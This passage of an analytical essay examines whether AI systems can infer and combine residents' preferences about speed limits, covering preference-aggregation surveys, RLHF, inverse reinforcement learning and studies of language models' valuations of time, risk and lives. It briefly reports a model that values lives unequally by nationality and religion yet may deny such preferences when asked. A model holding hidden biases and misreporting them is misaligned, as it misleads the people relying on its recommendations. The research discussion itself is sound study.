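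Judging by prospects also gives odd results when one victim is known. Suppose the council can either free a driver who is trapped in a wreck and will otherwise certainly die, or spend the money on cutting the risk of death for each of a million people by 10 in a million. The second option saves ten people on average. But the driver's prospect is by far the worst when people are compared one at a time, so the method seems to favour freeing the driver and letting an average of ten others die.

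Frick adds a test in which we break a policy into steps and check whether each step is justifiable to everyone when it happens. By this test, the council can't keep relying on residents' earlier prospects once an AI system has forecast who the likely victims are.

### Surveys about machines and traffic deaths

Researchers have asked the public about choices of this kind, mostly involving self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016), reports six online surveys with 1,928 US participants. In one of them, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants were less keen to ride in such a car, especially with family members. They also rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, from 0 to 100. The median was 59 with no regulation,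 and 21 if the government required cars to sacrifice passengers for the greater good.

These answers could all be coherent, because a person can want other people's cars to minimise deaths and their own car to protect them. But if everybody buys a protective car, everybody faces more danger from other people's cars. A rule against such cars could avoid this, but it might put people off buying self-driving cars. If self-driving cars crash much less often than human drivers, the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented.

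Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger project, the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pairs of outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which the car should choose. The pairs varied in nine respects, including the number of victims, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, though this preference was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries.

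A system that followed the average answer would often let an old person die to save a younger one. In 2017 a German government commission ruled out any distinction by age or sex in unavoidable crashes. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people chose to treat the potential victims equally when given that option. The original site didn't offer it, so it partly forced visitors to discriminate.

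Another objection is that cars almost never face these dilemmas. Eckersley notes that a car would have to predict a crash accurately and yet be unable to avoid it, and suggests that the trade-off between time saved and accident risk is a more fruitful question. Awad and colleagues offered their results as evidence of how the public might react to ethical rules for machines, not as rules to program into cars. The results show that large groups disagree about whose death is worse, but they contain almost nothing about how many hours of saved time would outweigh a death.

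### What training on pooled comparisons does

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people compare pairs of responses. Developers pool these comparisons, fit a single utility function to them, and train the model to produce responses that score highly on it.

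Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if developers have unlimited data and draw pairs of options at random, the fitted function ranks options by *Borda count*. Under this voting rule, an option's score is the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

This can give a different result from averaging utilities. Suppose the 60% of residents who drive value the present limits at 1 and the lower limits at 0, while the other 40% value the present limits at 0 and the lower ones at 3, with all these values already on a common scale. The average utility is 0.6 for the present limits and 1.2 for the lower ones, but 60% of the comparisons favour the present limits, so training would favour them too.

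A third option would combine the lower limits with badly timed traffic lights. Everyone values it at 0.1 less than the lower limits alone, so drivers rank it last and the others rank it second.

| Option | Average utility | Borda score | Borda score if drivers lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present limits | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Lower limits | 1.2 | 70% | 40% |
| Lower limits, bad lights | 1.1 | 20% | 50% |

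The lower limits now win, because they beat the version with bad lights in every comparison. Nobody has changed their mind about the first two options, so the change of winner violates Arrow's last condition. Whoever writes the options can therefore help one of them by adding slightly worse copies of it. Drivers can respond by falsely claiming to prefer bad lights to good ones, which makes the present limits win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

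Suppose instead that drivers had 3 units at stake and the others only 1. The present limits would then have the highest average utility and would win a majority against each alternative, but the Borda scores would still favour the lower limits. A comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much, so the comparisons are the same in both versions of the example, even though the option with the highest average utility is different. No method can therefore reliably recover average utility from comparisons like these, however many it has.

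Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which the two rules agree. If people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently from one option to the next, the fitted function ranks options by average utility. These conditions could roughly hold for many everyday requests to a chatbot, but they are unlikely to hold for road policies, where the same drivers lose from every cut in the speed limit.

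Their remedy is to fit a range of utilities to each option instead of a single number, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on a data set in which some raters had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit a harmful response, a standard model gave the harmful response the higher score 25% of the time. A version that scored each response by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, but was slightly less accurate on ordinary requests. In the city example, the council could use such ranges to see that residents disagree about lowering the limits, but it would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

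In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared training methods by the ratio, in the worst case, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that people answer less consistently when they care less, so their comparisons carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Even so, the worst-case ratio for standard RLHF is at least about twice that of the best method, and in some settings it has no upper limit. The best method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats by majority.

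*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025), recommends the same family of methods because they respect majorities. These methods would choose each of the three road policies with a probability of one third. They would also choose the present limits over the lower ones whether or not bad traffic lights were an option. However, if everyone reports their preferences without error, they choose what the 60% who drive prefer, even when the other 40% have three times as much at stake.

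### Keeping the objective uncertain

Eckersley proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. One version of his proposal uses a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proved that if a set of requirements forms a cycle, the system must leave at least two of the comparisons open. With the road policies, if the system accepted that wide roads beat cycle lanes and that cycle lanes beat closed streets, transitivity would force it to rank wide roads above closed streets, even though the third majority prefers closed streets.

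The other version gives each comparison a probability. Eckersley shows that in a cycle of *n* requirements, at least one has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. For the three road policies, if the system treats each group's ranking as equally likely to be correct, each majority's verdict has a one-third chance of being wrong, which is exactly this minimum.

He suggests that a system could act when one option is sufficiently more likely than the others to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision. Asking seems sensible for the road policies, since each has a one-third chance of being best. But the suggestion treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about a single correct ranking, even though drivers and cyclists may both know exactly what they want. The present speed limits also stay in force while the system waits for the council's answer, and people die at a rate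 of 60 a year.

Economists have reached similar partial rankings from Harsanyi's starting point. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended his theorem to people who can't rank every pair of options, by giving each person a set of utility functions (*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*). *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds that, under its version of the Pareto principle, society must take every combination of functions from those sets into account. Suppose every resident of the city wavers between accepting a risk of 5 in a million and a risk of 30 in a million to save ten hours. The lower limits then rank higher under one combination, and the present limits rank higher under another. If the city ranks a policy above another only when it ranks higher under every combination, it can't rank these two.

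Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace aggregation with standards that people agree on. The residents might agree, for instance, that road policy should not expose one group to much more danger than another. All three road policies would fail to meet that standard. A fourth policy with 15 deaths in each group would meet it, although it has the same total of 45 and would only tie with each of the others in a vote. Premise 3 is more plausible if it allows agreements like this one, but the council would then be relying on a view about fairness that nobody could infer from the residents' rankings of the policies.

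## What a system can infer about human preferences

Every method of combining the residents' preferences requires knowing those preferences, and few residents could state a trade-off rate between deaths and hours. According to premise 4, a system can learn the preferences from what people say or do. Driving is an obvious place to start, because residents choose their speed every day and slowing down makes their trips longer.

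### Working backwards from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem for behaviour that is already optimal. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another. They assume that the expert being observed maximises a weighted sum of known features.

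Suppose a resident drives 10 km to work on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, and the only features are his travel time and his own risk of death. The trip takes twelve minutes at 50 and ten at 60. Suppose also that driving at 60 doubles his risk of dying on the trip from 7.5 to 15 in a hundred million, and that driving at 70 doubles it again. He drives at 60, so he accepts the extra risk to save two minutes, which is 444,000 hours per expected death. Driving at 70 would save another 86 seconds, or 159,000 hours per additional expected death, and he doesn't do it. His trade-off rate therefore lies between 159,000 and 444,000 hours per death avoided. The city's lower limits would add 667,000 hours of travel per death avoided, which is above that range, so the system concludes that he wants to keep the present limits.

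This conclusion depends on his knowing the risks and choosing his speed accordingly. He might believe that every risk is a tenth of its true size, or he might drive at 60 out of habit.

| Why he drives at 60 | Hours he would give up per death avoided | Would he want the lower limits if he knew the risks? |
|---|---|---|
| He knows the risk and values his time highly | 159,000 to 444,000 | No |
| He thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size | 1.6 to 4.4 million | Yes |
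| Habit | Could be anything | Can't tell |

His speed is the same in every row, so a system that only records speeds can't choose between them.

Some ambiguity would remain even if he never made mistakes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because if nothing matters, no action is better than another. Ng and Russell therefore favoured simple reward functions, using a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. Multiplying all his rewards by ten would also leave his behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because it doesn't change his preferences. Watching him in more situations, such as on toll roads or when he is late, removes much of the remaining ambiguity.

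Real drivers are also inconsistent. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls its subject the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. That method belongs to a family that treats people as noisily rational. In the simplest version, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If our driver goes at 60 on nine days out of ten and at 50 on the tenth, then under this model driving at 60 is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to him than driving at 50. This works well for random lapses, which tend to cancel out, but badly for habits. If he speeds every day without thinking about it, the system treats every trip as further evidence that he prefers speeding.

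### Why simple explanations are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, would separate what the driver wants from the mistakes he makes.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and habit. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner produces exactly that behaviour from the reward function. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. A system therefore can't rule out any reward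 function from behaviour alone.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. These pairs are all compatible with the driver's behaviour, and all very short once the program contains the behaviour itself:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
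- He is perfectly rational, and what he wants is to do exactly what he does at every moment.
- He wants to avoid doing what he does at every moment, and he always picks the worst action by his own lights.

Their argument against simplicity then runs roughly as follows.

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward function gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour alone.
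2. The pairs in the list add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. A reasonable account of the driver also has to specify how large his errors are in each situation, and this information isn't in the behaviour.
4. So a system that prefers simple pairs will prefer the ones in the list to the reasonable one.

The first two steps are close to proofs, provided that the programming language isn't contrived to make the reasonable account short. The third is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's errors would have to include many such details. It would also have to specify what counts as an error, which people disagree about. In 1974,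 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle over independence. The participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A separate result does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the reasonable account of the driver, and have the planner first reverse the signs back, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. But in this new account the driver wants the opposite of what he wanted before, so a system that acted on it would try to get him killed.

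More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system can already predict the person perfectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either, so it makes no practical difference which is true. But the council's system has to change the speed limits, not just forecast how people will drive, so it matters a lot which preferences people have.

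### Adding assumptions and evidence

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. A passenger who sees the driver glance at the speedometer, swear and brake will conclude that the driver hadn't meant to go so fast. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they err. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set of them, together with plenty of data, would be enough for a machine to infer preferences too. Their result is therefore compatible with premise 4, as long as someone gives the system assumptions that it couldn't have learned from behaviour.

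Hardly anyone on the council would object to assuming that most drivers would rather not die, and this assumption rules out the account with reversed signs. Other assumptions can come from psychology. Owain Evans and colleagues built models in which a person may plan only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to the near future, and used them to infer these biases and the person's preferences together. But such a model can only find the errors that its designers thought of. If they left out the possibility that drivers underestimate risk, the system would infer that our driver values his life less than he actually does, and more data would make it more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

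The council could also ask the driver how dangerous he thinks his trip is, or tell him the true figure and see whether he slows down. It could watch him on an unfamiliar road, where habit has less influence. If he slows down after hearing the figure, he probably underestimated the risk. If he keeps to 60 on every road and can state the risk accurately, he probably values his time highly.

The speeding driver's answers and reactions are also behaviour, so the theorem covers them. They are still compatible with his wanting to be in danger and slowing down by mistake. They favour the ordinary explanation only if we assume that people who slow down on learning of a danger do so because they want to avoid it. That assumption is very easy to accept, so the theorem seems to be a minor obstacle in his case. The theorem matters much more when people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they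 might over the resident who opposed automated vehicles that would save 15 lives a year.

### Learning from comparisons

Instead of watching people, a system can ask them to choose between pairs of options. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of such choices in 1927. He supposed that an option's value to a person varies a little from one moment to the next, following a bell curve. Option *x* has mean value μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, and the person chooses *x* over *y* whenever *x* happens to have the higher value at that moment. If the two values vary independently, the probability of choosing *x* is

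P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose the lower limits have a mean value of 1.0 to a resident, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the present limits have a mean of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6 and the combined standard deviation is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so she chooses the lower limits with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. The system works backward from her choices. If she chose the lower limits in 73 of 100 comparisons, it would infer that their mean value is higher by about 0.6 times the combined standard deviation. Nobody will answer the same question a hundred times, so designers usually pool answers from many people, despite the problems this causes. They also often use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces Φ with a similar S-shaped curve.

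The model can't represent some preferences that people have. It places every option on a single line, so it can't represent preferences that consistently run in a circle. If a person usually chooses 30 km/h over 40 and 40 over 50, the model implies that she will usually choose 30 over 50. If she usually chooses 50 instead, the fitted model will treat part of her pattern as noise. It also can't distinguish indifference from a gap in her preferences, because either could lead her to choose each option about half the time.

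The model infers how much better one option is from how often the person chooses it, so it learns about strength of preference only when people don't always choose the same option. A resident asked to choose between 45 deaths and 60, with nothing else at stake, will choose 45 every time, and she will do the same when the choice is between 45 and 46. Both results fit any sufficiently large difference in value, so the system can't learn from them that saving fifteen people matters more to her than saving one. To find that out, it has to ask about trade-offs close enough to make her hesitate, such as one death against some number of lost hours. Asking more often won't correct errors that always push in the same direction. For example, a question about people who will "die" may make her more willing to gamble than one about people "saved", which shifts the means.

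### Learning while acting

In the methods described so far, the system learns first and acts later. In an *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the system learns while it acts. A person and a system share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with probabilities for various reward functions and revises them as it acts and observes the person. The person can take the system's learning into account. For example, a resident who wants quieter streets might drive unusually slowly for a week to show the system that preference.

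This arrangement is appealing because uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask people what they want. Suppose it is choosing speed limits for one resident, and lower limits would cut her risk of death by 15 in a million but add ten hours to her travel time. The system thinks it equally likely that she would accept an extra risk of 5 or of 30 in a million to save those ten hours. On the scale from 0 (death) to 1 (surviving with no lost hours), the lower limits leave her 10 millionths better off if the figure is 5 and 15 millionths worse off if it is 30. The average is a loss of 2.5 millionths, so a system that can't ask should keep the present limits, for a gain of zero. If it can ask and she answers correctly, it lowers the limits only when she wants that, for an average gain of 5 millionths.

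Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. The average gain from asking and doing as she says is

0.5 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.5 × *e* × 15 = 5 − 12.5*e*,

which is positive only if *e* is below 40%. If she is wrong more often than that, the system does better by this calculation to ignore an answer in favour of the lower limits. So how far the system defers to her depends on how reliable it takes her answers to be. If it trusts her too much, it will act on her mistakes, and if it trusts her too little, it will overrule her when she is right.

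An assistance game therefore needs a good model of how the person's behaviour relates to her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this model, the planner, can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The system's set of possible reward functions must also include the true one. If the resident mainly cares about whether children on foot bear a fair share of the risk, and the system's reward functions include only deaths and hours, it may become certain of a trade-off rate that she would reject. The standard version also assumes that she knows her own reward, which is doubtful for someone whose answer changes with the wording of the question.

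The mistakes a system makes while learning also have to be tolerable. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a system that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises the person by choosing badly, the person demonstrates what it should have done, and the aim is to keep the number of surprises low. This seems a sensible way to learn which route to work someone prefers, but it is a worse way to learn how much risk residents will accept, because 15 people a year may die while the system is learning, and residents would struggle to tell whether a change in deaths was due to the limits or to chance.

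### Language models as predictors of trade-offs

Large language models are trained on a lot of text in which people describe what they want, regret their mistakes and judge each other's choices, so they may have learned many of the assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide. Researchers have begun to test how well these models predict the trade-offs people make, mostly between money and time.

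In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a task from a 2001 study of American drivers. The model ranked 13 versions of a car trip that differed in price, duration and whether there were lorries on the road. The prompt gave the traveller's income, sex, age and education and the purpose of the trip, and the researchers collected 60 responses for each combination. They fitted a utility function to the rankings and divided the weight on time by the weight on cost to get the value of an hour. The average was $7.92, within the 2001 study's inflation-adjusted range of $6.02 to $10.56 for people.

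The model's valuations respond less to income than people's do, which the average does not show. When the imaginary traveller's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value the model placed on an hour saved rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. The model is therefore likely to overstate what poorer residents would pay to save time relative to richer ones.

The estimate also depended heavily on the prices in the question. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with more expensive options, at average prices ranging from $9.70 to $48.50 per hour saved, compared with $6.60 in the original. For a female graduate in her twenties who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business, their regressions put the model's value for an hour of her time at about $8 with the original prices and about $43 with the highest ones. People's answers shift in the same direction, so the model may be accurately imitating a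 human inconsistency. But the city's decision depends on whether an hour is worth more or less than $21.30, and a system could get either answer from GPT-4o by changing the prices. The study also covers only one model and compares it with one set of American data, which gave lower values than most studies do.

A test across countries found much less agreement between models. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied the user's country across 193 countries and the payment from $1 to $25, and estimated the payment at which each model switched from no to yes. These are averages over three wordings of the question:

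| Model | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 |

Every model set the highest payments for Europe, and most set the lowest for Africa. For DeepSeek and GLM, a country's mean income explained over 80% of the variation in payments. But the wording strongly affected the payments some other models set, and with one wording Mistral required $25 in every country. The $25 cap may also have distorted the higher figures.

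He and colleagues had no data on what people in each country would accept for the same delay, so they compared the payments with national income and a survey measure of patience. Their results therefore can't show which model predicts people best, but they do show that the models can't all be right, since one model's minimum payment for an African user was about a fifteenth of another's. If a council used one of these models to estimate the value of residents' time, the estimate would depend heavily on which model it picked.

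Models can also misjudge how much risk people will accept. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to predict the choices that 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing had made in a series of money lotteries. They gave the models each person's age, sex, education, income and city. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made, though o1-mini came closer. Predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing were less accurate when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English. If models also overestimated people's caution about risks of death, which the study did not test, a system would overestimate how many residents want the lower limits.

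More information about a person can change a model's choices considerably. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user and used their choices to estimate how much they would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were mostly higher than those of real guests in an earlier study. They fell when the prompt included cheap past choices or described the user as a student, and rose when it included expensive past choices or described a business traveller. Models should adjust in this way, but the problem with the speeding driver remains, because a list of past bookings doesn't show whether someone preferred cheap rooms or couldn't afford anything else that year.

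The closest evidence on how bad deaths are comes from Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026). Their *UtilityBench* estimates how harmful it would be if a chatbot answered various questions wrongly. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose is usually worse than one about a practice algebra problem. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would have the worst consequences for an ordinary adult who relied on it, and which would have the least bad. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to combine the judgements of several language models into one score for each of 15,000 questions. Then 25 master's and doctoral students did the same task for a sample of 1,500 questions.

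The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, people and models put about three quarters of question pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The agreement went beyond broad categories, such as medicine being more serious than trivia. When Lei and colleagues randomly shuffled the models' scores within each of 38 groups of similar questions, none of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one.

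This is good evidence that models, taken together, can roughly predict which consequences people consider worse. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the students' own ranking, since the correlation rose as the researchers included more human judgements. But 25 students don't represent a city's residents, and the 0.71 describes several models' pooled judgements rather than any one model's. A ranking also doesn't contain a trade-off rate, so a system could order a thousand accidents exactly as residents would and still be unable to estimate how many hours they would give up to prevent a fatal crash.

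Most of these tests also take people's choices or judgements as the correct answer. So if a model predicts that our driver will speed tomorrow and he does, the prediction counts as correct whether he values his time, misjudges the risk or acts from habit. A more useful test for the council would be to have the model predict how residents' answers will change once they have seen the risks drawn as dots on a page, then show residents the dots and check the prediction.

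## Whether language models rank outcomes involving deaths coherently

A language model that predicts what residents want can also have its own ranking of outcomes. If the council asks it to recommend a speed limit and the evidence about residents has gaps, the model may fill them using that ranking. The recommendation would then rest partly on the model's preferences, which the council could mistake for something the system had learned about residents. This threatens premise 4 only if models have such rankings and act on them.

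### Choices among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. Models sometimes favour one letter regardless of content, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They usually repeated each prompt ten times. They then fitted Thurstone's model of noisy choice to the answers to estimate an average utility for each outcome.

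In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

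These results make it unlikely that models answer such questions at random, but they are weaker evidence about how models handle difficult choices. Most sets of three outcomes from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes have an obvious order, so a model could avoid nearly all cycles and still give inconsistent answers about whether 45 deaths and ten lost hours are better than 60 deaths and no lost hours.

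The forced answers also can't show that the models' preferences are complete. When neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o tended to answer A whichever order the outcomes were listed in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because the utilities fitted better when they counted such pairs as ties. But the same pattern would appear if a model didn't rank the two outcomes at all, even as equal.

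Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the claim of coherence. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. If a reward delayed by *t* months is worth 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of its original value, $1,000 now beats $1,500 in six months, but $1,500 in 30 months beats $1,000 in 24. Someone who judges by this curve at every date will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the smaller one becomes available. A system that treated deaths this way might plan to wait for the better of two road safety schemes, then choose the worse one because it was quicker.

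### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues asked about various quantities of each and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Here *N* is the quantity, such as the number of lives in one country, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each good has its own *a* and *b*. Two quantities are equally good when their curves reach the same height, which gives an exchange rate between the goods. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. The researchers note that the same model may generate a denial when asked directly about such preferences.

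If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is the same for any number of lives, and a rate of ten to one means that their values of *b* differ by *a* × ln 10, or about 2.3*a*. If *a* differs, the rate changes with the number of lives, so a single figure only summarizes it. For example, if *a* is 1 for the United States and 1.2 for Japan, one Japanese life could be worth ten American lives, while 100 Japanese lives would be worth about 2,500, or 25 each.

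In the city, a system that followed the ten-to-one rate would save one Japanese resident over nine American residents. Its choices could be transitive even though hardly any resident would accept them. Making a model's preferences more coherent therefore wouldn't bring them closer to the residents' preferences, and could make a bias like this one more consistent.

The word "implied" in the prompt leaves room for another explanation. A model might treat lives saved in a poor country as a sign that health care there is improving, and prefer the outcome for that reason. This could help explain why GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China and the United States, but not why it ranked Japanese lives above American ones.

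### The attitude to risk in the curve

The logarithm also has consequences for gambles. Set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, which doesn't affect how the curve ranks gambles. Saving 100 lives for certain then has a utility of ln 100, or 4.61. An even chance of saving 1,000 lives or one life has an expected utility of

0.5 × ln 1,000 + 0.5 × ln 1 = 3.45.

The curve gives the gamble the same value as saving 32 people for certain. Saving 100 people for certain therefore ranks higher, although the gamble saves about 500 lives on average.

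This attitude to risk is a side effect of using a logarithm, which the researchers chose because it fitted the utilities closely. Many other rising curves would give the same ranking when the number of lives is certain. If utility equalled the number of lives, for example, more lives would still be better, but the gamble would win easily. The ten-to-one exchange rate doesn't have this weakness, because if ten American lives and one Japanese life have equal utility, any stretching of the scale that applies to both will keep them equal.

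A defender could answer that the risk attitude belongs to the model if its choices among gambles match the curve. The lottery tests partly support this, since larger models came closer to expected utility. But they covered outcomes in general, such as sums of money and election results, so they are only indirect evidence about gambles with lives.

The curve is also useless near zero, because ln 0 is minus infinity. An expected-utility maximiser that used it would choose to save one person for certain over any gamble that might save nobody, even a gamble that would almost certainly save a million people. It would reject the city's untested traffic-control scheme, no matter how many deaths the scheme could prevent, because there is a two-in-three chance that it would prevent none.

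Scoring outcomes by minus the logarithm of deaths, instead of the logarithm of lives saved, reverses the attitude to risk. A certain 100 deaths scores −4.61, and an even chance of one death or 1,000 scores −3.45 on average, so the gamble ranks higher. Designers who fitted the same kind of curve to lives saved and to deaths would get a system that avoids risk in the first case and seeks it in the second, much like the students in the disease problem.

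### Making an outcome better or worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study into a *ladder* of seven versions, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps.

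Each model then compared every step with each of 30 other outcomes 20 times. This produced 3,000 sequences per model, each containing seven win rates. A sequence passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of sequences passed. If seven different win rates came in random order, one sequence in 5,040 would pass.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding which step is better. The models could choose step 5 over step 4 and still choose step 4 more often than step 5 when each was compared with the same third outcome.

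Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, usually helped:

| Model | Sequences that passed without reasoning | Sequences that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that training small models to imitate large ones complicates the comparison.

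Outcomes about "life and species" were the most coherent category, with pass rates of 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. This seems mildly encouraging for a system that has to rank deaths, because the category contains only four of the 100 ladders. The instructions for writing ladders also asked for changes in quality or severity instead of number, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model ranks 45 deaths as better than 60. A model can pass without responding to the steps at all. If it always chooses to save a species, regardless of the version or the rival outcome, that outcome's win rate is 100% at every step, and the model passes because the rate never falls.

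The test is strict in other respects. A drop from ten wins in 20 to nine fails a whole sequence. Curves that only rise or only fall fitted the win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit), so many of the failures were probably small reversals. The ladders may also have caused some failures. In one check of whether each step changed only the intended property, 9 of 146 candidate ladders passed outright, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept inconclusive ladders if they passed the other checks. The 59.5% could therefore understate the models' coherence because of these strict rules, or overstate it because of unresponsive sequences.

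### The same choice inside a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options or put the questions after unrelated software logs. None of these changes gave the model a different reason for making the choice.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead had models choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The models could write a few hundred words of reasoning before choosing. The researchers tested five models on all 1,225 pairs from a list of 50 outcomes, which included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, receiving or owing money, and events such as nuclear war.

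Each model's overall ranking of outcomes stayed similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in two contexts. Rankings within narrower groups of outcomes were less stable. For outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and one Qwen model's correlation fell to 0.42 between its two most different contexts. Over the whole list, an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

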